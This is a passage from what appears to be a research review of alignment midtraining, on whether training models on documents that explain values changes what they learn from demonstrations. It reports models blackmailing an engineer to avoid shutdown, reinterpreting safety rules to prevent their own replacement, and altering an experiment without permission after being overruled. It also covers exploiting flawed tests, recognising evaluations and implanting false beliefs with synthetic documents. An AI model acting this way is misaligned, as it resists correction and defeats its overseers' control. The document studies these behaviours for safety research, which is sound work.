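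Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls. Predicting text drawn at random from any possible room gave no benefit, so predicting structured text isn't helpful in itself. When the text fitted the room but ignored what the agents had just done, they learned the basic task much more slowly and didn't learn the experimenting task at all. Reconstructing the image of the room wasn't a substitute either. Agents that learned to do this but not to predict explanations solved the basic task 61.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that did both.

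Lampinen and colleagues also compared agents that predicted explanations with agents that received them as input. Those that only received them did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that did both performed worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the text from input to output without learning about the objects. This may not carry over to language models, which can already read. They cite research on language tasks by Hase and Bansal, who found no improvement from using explanations as targets but some from retrieving them as inputs.

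All of these controls come from tasks with a single right answer. A researcher who repeats the test with separated features should also run these controls, and add explanations that name the wrong texture, such as "dotted" for a striped object. These explanations would show whether an agent has to learn about textures or only produce words for them.

No language-model study seems to have repeated this experiment with features of objects. The closest successors vary the motive behind an action.

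### One set of cheese preferences, two reasons

A *model spec* is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In *model spec midtraining*, developers train a pretrained model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it before fine-tuning the model on demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced the method in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) because demonstrations often fit several principles, and a model may learn the wrong one.

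Li and colleagues illustrate this with demonstration chats in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favour American products, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that attributes the preferences to affordability and another that attributes them to support for America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

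The copies generalised differently to subjects that the chats never covered. The affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times. They also trained models on the documents and on general instruction-following data, but not on the cheese chats, and these generalised less well. (The same post reports results on harmful behaviour by agents and a comparison of specs, which the next section takes up.)

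This is good evidence that documents can affect what a model learns from fixed demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the model prefers cream cheese *because* it is affordable, since the demonstrations may have taught a preference for cream cheese and the documents a separate preference for cheap goods. We could test this by changing the facts. For example, we could tell the affordability copy that Brie costs a third as much as cream cheese in this shop. If its cheese preference depends on affordability, it should switch to Brie. For the pro-America copy, the prompt could describe a Brie made in Wisconsin and a cream cheese made in France.

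The two values would also be easier to compare in a choice where they conflict. A researcher could ask both copies to choose between a cheap imported scarf and an expensive American one, instead of measuring one value by product choices and the other by political opinions.

### A Bayesian account of the cheese experiment

Bayes' rule shows how documents could settle which explanation is right when the demonstrations leave this open. Suppose there are three possible explanations for the assistant's cheese preferences: it values affordability (probability 0.1), favours America (0.1), or just likes these cheeses (0.8). To update on new evidence, we multiply each explanation's probability by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1.

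The demonstrations are equally probable under all three accounts, so they multiply each probability by the same number. After a thousand of them the probabilities are still 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Now suppose the documents are 20 times as probable if the assistant values affordability as they are under either of the other accounts. Then

P(affordability) = (0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 2/2.9 ≈ 0.69

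The probability of the America account falls to 0.03 and that of the cheese-only account to 0.28. For the probability of the affordability account to reach 0.9, the documents would have to favour it by 81 to 1.

This version doesn't explain why documents alone had a weaker effect, because the demonstrations contribute nothing in it. The example assumes the assistant already has these cheese preferences, but before fine-tuning it more likely has none. Suppose we give that fourth possibility a probability of 0.9 and shrink the others to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08. The demonstrations rule out the fourth possibility, and the documents favour affordability over each of the others by 20 to 1. The table gives the resulting probability that the assistant values affordability.

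| | No cheese demonstrations | Cheese demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Affordability documents | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Documents and demonstrations together do much more than the sum of their separate effects. The excess, called the *interaction*, is

0.69 − 0.10 − 0.17 + 0.01 = 0.43

The interaction should be positive if documents give a model a reason for what it later learns to do, and near zero if they only make it favour affordability more in general.

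Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, where they reproduced the cheese experiment on six open models, with two values for each. Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The interaction in their Llama model was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while in Mistral Nemo it was 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability. In three of the models, the pro-America documents produced stronger pro-America sentiment without the cheese demonstrations than with them.

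Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects are small and inconsistent at this scale. They trained each model once and couldn't obtain all of the original data and scoring code, so some of the disagreement with Li and colleagues may come from differences in method. But their results weaken the claim that documents shape how a model interprets its demonstrations, since much of the shift occurred without any cheese demonstrations.

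A positive interaction could also arise because training on cheese chats teaches a model to express preferences at all, and a more opinionated model may reveal more of what it learned from the documents. A researcher could test this by replacing the cheese chats with the same number of chats expressing preferences that fit neither value, such as a fondness for even numbers. If these raised affordable choices just as much, the increase would not depend on the link between cheese and affordability.

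### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues ran a larger experiment in an invented world, where a model's earlier knowledge should matter less. The model acts as a clerk who assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. One set of documents describes AI clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, and another describes AI clerks who follow the Qalvori Charter, a set of rules that ignore cost. For example, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, and crews with fewer voyages that year have priority.

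All the models then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the right one under the Charter. In the test, these were different crews. The table below shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew. The first column is for the model trained on these demonstrations alone. For the other two, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with examples in which the motives conflict and the clerk follows one.

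| Documents | Motives always agree | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the motives always agreed, the documents largely determined which one the model followed. The effect depended on model size, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed no effect at any of the document quantities tested. A null result from a very small model is therefore weak evidence about larger ones.

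The 164 conflicting examples had a very large effect. Baines and colleagues say the examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's (46% against 38%).

The Bayesian account makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both motives equally well, so among the demonstrations, only the 164 conflicting ones are evidence about which motive is right. Even if each of these were only 1.1 times as probable under the profit motive as under the other, together they would favour profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million to 1. A learner that had absorbed the Charter documents well could still conclude that this clerk cares about profit.

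But the simplest Bayesian account doesn't fit all the numbers. If we treat the rate of Charter choices as the probability the model assigns to the Charter motive, the documents should multiply the odds by the same factor regardless of the demonstrations. With ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter documents raised the odds of choosing the Charter's crew from 37:63 to 90:10, a factor of about 15. With 2% of examples favouring profit, the odds rose only from 5:95 to 13:87, a factor of about 3. The conflicting examples therefore seem to have not only outweighed the documents but also reduced their influence. These figures are rough because each percentage comes from a single trained model.

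The Charter-trained model's choices changed after the 2% of profit examples, but it knew the rules about as well as before and said about as often that it preferred following rules to making a profit. A tester who relied on its stated values would have missed the change in its choices.

Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. This test resembles the switching-point test but varies price instead of the probability of upset. As the price rose, the Charter-trained model kept choosing the Charter's crew after ambiguous demonstrations, but chose it less often after the profit examples. The model still remembered the rules, so its preference or attention may have changed, or it may have come to believe that whoever is asking wants the cheapest crew.

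If the problem is attention, a reminder should help. At test time, Baines and colleagues told Charter-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B to act as AI dispatchers or to follow the Charter, without listing its rules. Neither prompt made a significant difference, but listing the rules did. This counts somewhat against attention as the main explanation, though the models may have needed the details of the rules and not just the Charter's name.

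The content of the documents matters as well. About half of the Charter documents worked through a case and chose a crew, which makes them close to demonstrations. In Gemma 3 12B, the full set of documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases with the same amount of general description, the rate reached only 37%, so most of the effect in that model depended on the worked cases. A researcher who wants to know what reasons contribute should leave such cases out of the documents.

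Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, on a version of Gemma 4. When this model answered without reasoning first, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by only about 8 percentage points over unrelated text. A version that reasoned first often cited the Charter, sometimes word for word, and chose the cheapest crew anyway. Lampinen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and found much larger effects, but their agents predicted explanations throughout training, and many of those explanations were about the choice the agent had just made. The agents and tasks were also very different, so we don't know whether this timing explains the difference in results.

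### Whether the model learned a value or a fact about itself

The cheese documents contain more than reasons for liking certain cheeses. The pro-America set released for *Model Spec Midtraining* has 6,400 documents about "Llama", an assistant made by Meta. They include product reviews by Llama, transcripts of its conversations, and instructions for people who grade its answers. The 1,400 documents under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy" are mostly about Llama's attachment to America.

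A Llama model could learn several things from this. It could come to believe that it is an assistant that favours American products, or that graders reward answers that favour them. It could come to prefer American products whatever it believes about itself and its graders. Or it could start to take account of where products come from, which it had previously ignored. On the persona account, believing that it is an assistant that favours American products might be enough to make the model prefer them.

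To test whether the model's belief about itself matters, a researcher could keep the cheese chats but make the documents about another assistant, with an invented name and maker. If the model no longer generalised to new subjects, the effect depended on the model taking the documents to be about itself. If it still did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might assume that all assistants are alike. The Charter documents were about AI clerks in general and still changed the model's choices. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) also used documents about AI systems in general to change what a model generalised from later fine-tuning, though the result did not carry over robustly to a smaller and a larger model. It would therefore help to add a version about a human food columnist with the same cheese preferences, held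 for the same reasons.

A stricter control gives both copies the same reasons in equal amounts and changes only who holds them. One copy reads documents in which Llama values affordability and the invented assistant favours America. The other reads documents with these roles reversed. Both then train on the same cheese chats and answer as Llama. If R is how often a copy chooses the more affordable option on new subjects, the effect of attribution is

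R(Llama values affordability, other favours America) − R(Llama favours America, other values affordability)

This test has the same structure as the one Højmark and colleagues used for graders. Both copies read the same number of arguments for affordability, so mere exposure to those arguments can't produce a gap. A large gap would mean that the model's choices depend on which values it read were its own. A gap near zero would count against this, if each copy can correctly report which assistant holds which value.

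A large gap would still not show that the model has only a belief, because that belief may have changed its preferences. Telling the model that the documents were wrong about it, as in the test described earlier, could show whether its preferences still depend on the belief.

Two other changes to the documents would test the remaining possibilities. The researcher could leave out the instructions for graders and everything else about how people score Llama's answers. If this shrank the effect more than removing the same number of other documents did, a belief about graders was probably contributing. The researcher could also write documents that report only the price and origin of each cheese, without suggesting that anyone cares about either. If the cheese chats then generalised to affordable art and clothes, drawing the model's attention to price would be enough, without explaining why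 affordability matters.

### The same design for critiques

No published experiment seems to have used this design with critiques of a language model's own answers. A researcher could adapt the earlier sales example, in which a model agrees with a user whose growth figure is wrong. The researcher would collect messages in which correcting a wrong figure also protects the user's money, and write one corrected answer for each. Every copy of the model would learn the same answers.

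The copies would differ only in the critiques of the original, flattering answers. One copy would get critiques of the model for agreeing even though the figure was wrong, and the other would get critiques of it for agreeing even though the user stood to lose money. The researcher shouldn't have the model revise its own answers using the critiques, because different critiques would lead to different answers and the copies would no longer learn the same behaviour. Instead, each copy could learn to predict the critique that follows each flattering answer, as in Song and colleagues' method, and learn the corrected answers separately.

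The test would use two kinds of new message. In one, a figure is wrong but the error is harmless, such as the wrong founding year in a toast at an office party. The other contains a plan whose figures are all right but which is likely to lose the user's savings. The percentages below are hypothetical.

| Critiques in training | Corrects harmless errors | Warns about risky plans |
|---|---|---|
| About accuracy | 70% | 40% |
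| About the user's money | 45% | 65% |

In this example, each copy does better on the cases its critiques are about. If one copy had become more critical of users in general, it would probably have scored higher in both columns. A third copy, trained to predict critiques of other answers, would show how much of the effect comes from learning critique text, whether or not it matches the answer.

The researcher should train each copy several times, because critiques may have much smaller effects than millions of words of documents, and a ten-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

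## Adding reasons to the same actions

The cheese and shipping experiments do not show whether a developer gains more by adding reasons than by adding further examples of the right action. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have published comparisons that address this question by measuring whether models take harmful actions when working as agents.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

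The comparisons use an open-source evaluation from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. In a typical scenario, a model handles a company's email. Its system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) gives it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that the company is about to shut the model down and that Kyle, who will carry out the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him or accept the shutdown. In other scenarios, it can leak company data or put an employee in danger. The *misalignment rate* is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

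A model that refuses here gives up the means to pursue its goal, but if it believes the scenario is a story or a test, it loses nothing by refusing. A lower rate could therefore come from a new belief about its situation or from a new preference.

### Demonstrations with more ethical reasoning

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like those in the evaluation. They had Claude respond to the scenarios, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not taken the harmful option. Training on these transcripts lowered the average misalignment rate across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

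The researchers then added an instruction to Claude's system prompt while it wrote the answers, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again removed any transcript with the harmful action. The remaining answers discussed ethics more, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The datasets ranked similarly when the researchers repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

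| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Filtered answers to test-like scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Filtered answers written under the extra instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More answers of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

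Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. These reasons appeared in Claude's visible answers, since the researchers had turned off its separate private reasoning.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because the first dataset also contained reasons. In a sample answer written without the extra instruction, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The actions also differed, except that Claude never took the harmful option in either dataset. In a sample answer written with the instruction, Claude plans to document the situation, object openly and use proper channels, while in the other it resolves to put safety before speed.

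There is a further difference in how much each dataset could teach. Suppose Claude already resisted temptation in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did on average in the tests. The filter would then keep answers that Claude was likely to write anyway. Learning always to resist means raising a probability from 0.78 to 1, and each transcript supplies only

−log₂ 0.78 ≈ 0.36 bits

of information about that choice, roughly a third of what a coin toss supplies. The answers written under the extra instruction were less like Claude's usual ones from start to finish, so training on them had more to change. Some of the change may also have come from traces of the deleted instruction, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that removing harmful actions doesn't remove what a generating prompt leaves in the data.

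The prompt in the training data also matters. Kutasov and colleagues report lowering the rate further by putting a system prompt that urges ruthlessness before well-behaved answers. A model can learn more from an answer when the prompt makes that answer less likely, even if the answer gives the same reasons.

To isolate the effect of the reasons, a researcher could train one copy of the model on the filtered answers with a paragraph of relevant ethical reasoning added to each and nothing else changed. A second copy would train on the same answers with an equally long and well-written paragraph about logistics, and a third on the same answers with ethical reasons that don't apply to the case. If only the relevant reasons lowered the rate, then length, writing quality and general talk of ethics couldn't explain the drop.

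### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the best dataset that Kutasov and colleagues built, Claude advises users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. Claude does not face the temptation itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude sets out the considerations but declines to name a threshold, because the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

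Three million tokens of such advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broad set of simulated conversations and tasks. This is better evidence of a value than a low score on one test, because advising someone in a chat is quite different from resisting temptation as an agent.

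The two do share a theme, because the pipeline that produced the advice began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. A model then picked out relevant principles from *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and priorities it wants Claude to have, and wrote the dilemmas to test them. The data therefore cover a new setting for a problem the researchers already had in mind, and may help less with problems nobody has anticipated.

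Sample transcripts suggest that the model could already recognize blackmail before training. In the blackmail scenario, an untrained model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead, reasoning that being shut down would end its service to American interests. After training on advice, a model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a violation of privacy and of its values, and accepted the shutdown. The trained model may object more strongly to blackmail, or recognizing an act as blackmail may now affect its choice when previously it didn't. Kutasov and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its choice.

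#### The final rewrite

In the last step of the advice pipeline, a fresh copy of Claude reviews each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate.

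This applies the method of revising and imitating described earlier to values instead of summaries, which makes it some of the most relevant evidence on critiques of a model's own answers. But the researchers removed the review and the rewrite together, so the result doesn't show that a written critique was necessary. Bai and colleagues' large models did about as well without one.

The 19% result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the reasons caused the improvement. Claude had written the unrevised advice under a system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution, so the advice probably already contained ethical reasoning. In the test-like scenarios, a similar instruction had been enough to reach 3%. The advice dataset was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but the rewrite must have added something important, perhaps better reasons, a different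 recommendation or a more consistent character.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, who adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash, also think critique and rewriting is the step most worth getting right. They recommend that teams on a tight budget save their best model for it. Their advice is based on experience, and they didn't report a comparison that isolates the effect of the critique.

They did test whether some features of the wording could account for their gains. Answers in their chat data often opened by validating the user's feelings or by giving a direct verdict on what the user had said. Removing answers with either opening and retraining made no clear difference to how often the model endorsed a simulated user's delusions, and all the trained models did much better than the original. However, this was a weak test, because filtering only reduced the emotional openings in the model's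 own answers from 26% to 20% and the direct verdicts from 52% to 41%.

### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models misbehave in these scenarios partly because they read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story would do. This hypothesis is about belief, because it concerns what the model expects of AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

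They tried to change the expectation by training a base model on 14 million tokens of model-written stories in which an AI follows the constitution, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Misalignment fell significantly, even though none of the stories targeted the situations in the tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 65% is much higher than the 22% above because it covers only blackmail, in a model that had little safety training.

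Stories can describe a character's reasons and state of mind along with its actions. Adding about 12,000 stories that did this, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the inner narration was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect. A researcher could test this by removing only the narration from the stories.

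These experiments also lack a control in which the AIs in the documents behave badly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, supplies one, with a different model and different documents. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents each. In one set, AIs chose the aligned action, and in the other they chose the misaligned one, with an account of why they had rejected the alternative. All the copies, including one without such documents, then had the same reasoning training but no safety training. (The next section considers how well the effects of documents last through training of this kind.)

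On most chat evaluations, the copies trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The researchers suggest that both kinds may have made alignment more salient to the model, which would be an effect on attention. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three copies were indistinguishable. Blackmail was an exception. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best, so the content mattered, but even the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on neither. Exposure to the subject could likewise explain some of the fall from 65% to 19% in the Anthropic experiment, whatever the stories recommended.

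#### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many models trained on different mixtures of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also followed it more closely when answering open-ended questions and did better in the blackmail test. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had to some extent internalised the content.

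But the models also differed in how many documents they had read, and reading more could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail. A fairer comparison would use models that had read the same amount. In other results, recall and behavior didn't always improve together. At Google DeepMind, the first models trained on documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving open-ended alignment scores, and they can't fully explain why.

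The format of the text affects recall more than it affects conduct. When Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values, models learned the facts of the constitution less well from the chats than from the original documents. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers think a model trained on such chats may partly learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

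They also asked the open-ended questions in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The answers still differed when later training included good answers in line with the constitution, and they found the same difference even in Claude Opus 4.5. They think the model still doesn't fully identify with the character called Claude. On the persona account, we would expect this from a model that has learned facts about a character but doesn't always answer as that character.

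The two questions measure only stated views. A tester could repeat the blackmail test on a document-trained model, giving the AI a different name each time. If the blackmail rate fell only when the AI was called Claude, the documents would have taught the model how Claude behaves. If it fell under every name, the change would be broader, though it could still be a belief about AIs in general.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

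*Model Spec Midtraining*, the source of the cheese experiment, has a second part on agents. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and trained two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, on documents that discuss the spec. They then fine-tuned both models on short conversations that follow it. The conversations came in two versions, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

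The documents and demonstrations together reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Demonstrations with reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48% and 14%. Because those demonstrations also contain reasons, the difference shows the benefit of putting reasons and rules in documents as well. A comparison more relevant to this section uses demonstrations without reasoning. In both models, training on the documents and then on these demonstrations outperformed training on demonstrations with reasoning but no documents.

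The advantage of training on the documents may shrink with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many demonstrations with reasoning to reach the same misalignment rate. But with the most demonstrations, the rate was close to zero with or without the documents. Enough demonstrations may therefore teach the same thing as the documents do. Alternatively, the models trained with and without the documents may still have differed in ways that this evaluation is too easy to detect. Li and colleagues trained each model in this comparison only once.

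The spec mixes claims about facts with claims about what matters. For example, it explains that reasoning that the end justifies the means can go wrong because a model's knowledge is limited, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. A model has changed a belief if it refrains from blackmail because it doubts its own judgment, and a preference if it refrains because it minds replacement less. To distinguish them, a tester could reduce the model's reason for doubt by adding independent confirmation of its information to the emails, then see whether it goes back to blackmail.

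The model's beliefs about its developers may also have changed. In a discussion of the work, Li and colleagues said they had started from models already trained as assistants for the agentic tests, to find out whether the method helps production models. One commenter worried that a model aware of its own situation might infer from such documents how its developers want it to appear, and act that way.

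#### What explanations add to a list of rules

Li and colleagues tested more directly what reasons contribute by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were the same length, and the researchers trained on equal amounts of documents and demonstrations for all three.

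Adding either reasons or subrules to the spec led to lower misalignment rates than the rules alone, which counts against the idea that reasons are uniquely effective. The two additions differed most clearly in their effect on what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For instance, a model might decide that a rule about preventing harm requires it to prevent its own replacement.

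| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence here that reasons have an effect that extra text on the same subject doesn't. But the two specs may have differed in clarity, or in how well the models that wrote the training data could use them. The measure also depends on what models write in their reasoning, and a model trained on explanations of a rule may only have learned to write about the rule in approved terms.

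Li and colleagues suggest that explanations help models interpret rules accurately and also make them less inclined to twist the rules. The first effect would be a change of belief about what the rules mean, and the second would probably be a change of preference. A tester could take the model trained on rules alone and remove the threat of replacement while keeping the rule equally relevant. If the model still misread the rule, it had probably misunderstood it, but if it now read the rule correctly, it had misread it earlier to avoid being replaced.

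### Independent checks

Baines and colleagues re-measured the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, re-measured | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

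The results for Qwen2.5 hold up well. For Qwen3, adding the documents reduced the rate by only about 3 points more than the demonstrations alone did, compared with 7 in the original figures. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and got similar rates, but they reused the released midtraining weights and demonstrations, so they haven't shown that a new set of documents would work as well.

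They then replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that violate the spec. Replacing 2% raised the misalignment rate of the document-trained Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, the rate of the model with no added training. Without the documents, replacing 2% produced a rate of 65%. So the documents gave some protection against conflicting examples, but much less than Li and colleagues' own test had suggested. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations violated the spec.

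If a model learns the principles behind a spec, it should also follow rules that no demonstration covers. Baines and colleagues tested this in their shipping world by demonstrating only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing a clerk apply them.

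In a second test, the documents described an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and the demonstrations used four of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four rules 75% of the time before the demonstrations and 50% after 1,024 of them. Perhaps it inferred that programmers don't use the rules missing from the demonstrations. Neither set of documents gave reasons for its rules the way a constitution does, so these results are better evidence about the limits of descriptions than of reasons.

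The work at Google DeepMind is the closest to a replication by another major developer. On four safety evaluations, including a version of agentic misalignment, chat data that demonstrated the desired traits helped every time, while documents helped in most cases. The team did not compare actions with and without reasons. They spent weeks getting no benefit from documents and often found that training on them damaged the model's abilities. That damage can make the training look successful, because a model that can no longer use its email tool can't send a threat. A falling misalignment rate therefore means little unless the model still completes ordinary tasks with the same tools.

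Models can also improve broadly without added explanations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they added tools the model didn't need and more varied system prompts to their reinforcement learning on harmful requests, the model improved faster on the misalignment tests. Variety in training may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of reasons, since answers that discuss ethics are also more varied than bare refusals.

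### Whether the models recognise a test

The models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in their pretraining data. But later training on thousands of similar scenarios could teach a model to recognise that kind of test. This would fit the finding that this training lowered the misalignment rate on the tests without lowering it on held-out measures in Anthropic's automated assessment.

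Test recognition is a less natural explanation for the advice dataset, in which no agent faces a temptation, but a model could still learn from it that a sharp ethical dilemma is usually a test of its ethics. OpenAI's researchers likewise say that training on documents may make models more aware of evaluations instead of more aligned. A tester could check for this with the belief-reversal method, by training one copy of the model trained on reasons with documents that describe such email scenarios as real deployments, and another copy with documents that describe them as tests. If only the copy told that they were tests behaved well, the model's restraint would depend on believing it was being watched.

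Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of failures and worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models on Anthropic's infrastructure. They have applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment evaluation, but they don't claim that this rules out harmful action elsewhere.

Newer scenarios support that caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent running the experiment had already objected, and the project lead had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5, though they told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce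 failures and had refined this one partly against Opus 4.5, so these are not typical rates. We also can't attribute the interventions to training on reasons, because models from other developers intervened too, including GPT-5.5 in 7 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8.

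## What survives further training

After teaching a model a set of values, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning on coding, maths and other tasks, which may weaken what they taught or change its effects. This later training also tests whether the model holds those values, because a model can profess and defend a view yet generalise from new experience as if it didn't hold it.

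Suppose a model says that exploiting a flaw in a test is acceptable when its developers are looking for flaws, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for exploiting flawed coding tests. If the model really treats such exploits as acceptable, it should learn to exploit tests and little else. If it only repeats the view, it may learn that it is an assistant that cheats, and start deceiving users as well.

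On the persona account, we can illustrate this with numbers. Say the model gives a probability of 0.05 to the assistant it writes as being ill-intentioned. An ill-intentioned assistant would exploit a flawed test 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one 10% of the time. Once training has made the assistant exploit a test, the probability that it is ill-intentioned rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

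But if exploiting tests is acceptable, a well-meaning assistant might do it just as often, and the probability stays at 0.05. The model learns different things from the same experience depending on what it already believes, so a tester can use the outcome to check that belief.

### How deep implanted beliefs go

Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents look solid before any further training. *Believe It or Not* measures the depth of a belief in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly. *Robustness* is whether the model still believes the claim under scrutiny and argument. The third measure is whether the model's activations represent the claim the same way they represent true statements.

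The researchers implanted 24 false claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

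Models trained on documents usually passed these tests. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also used it in related tasks, but they often gave it up under pressure, and their activations differed from those for genuine knowledge. Models whose weights were edited directly did worse than either group. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

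These results are strong evidence that documents can do more than teach a model to repeat a sentence. But the claims were about facts, and the judge skipped answers that didn't clearly fit either version, which may make the beliefs look more consistent than they were. The tests also show only how a model uses a belief, not how the belief affects what the model learns next.

### A prompt that changes what training teaches

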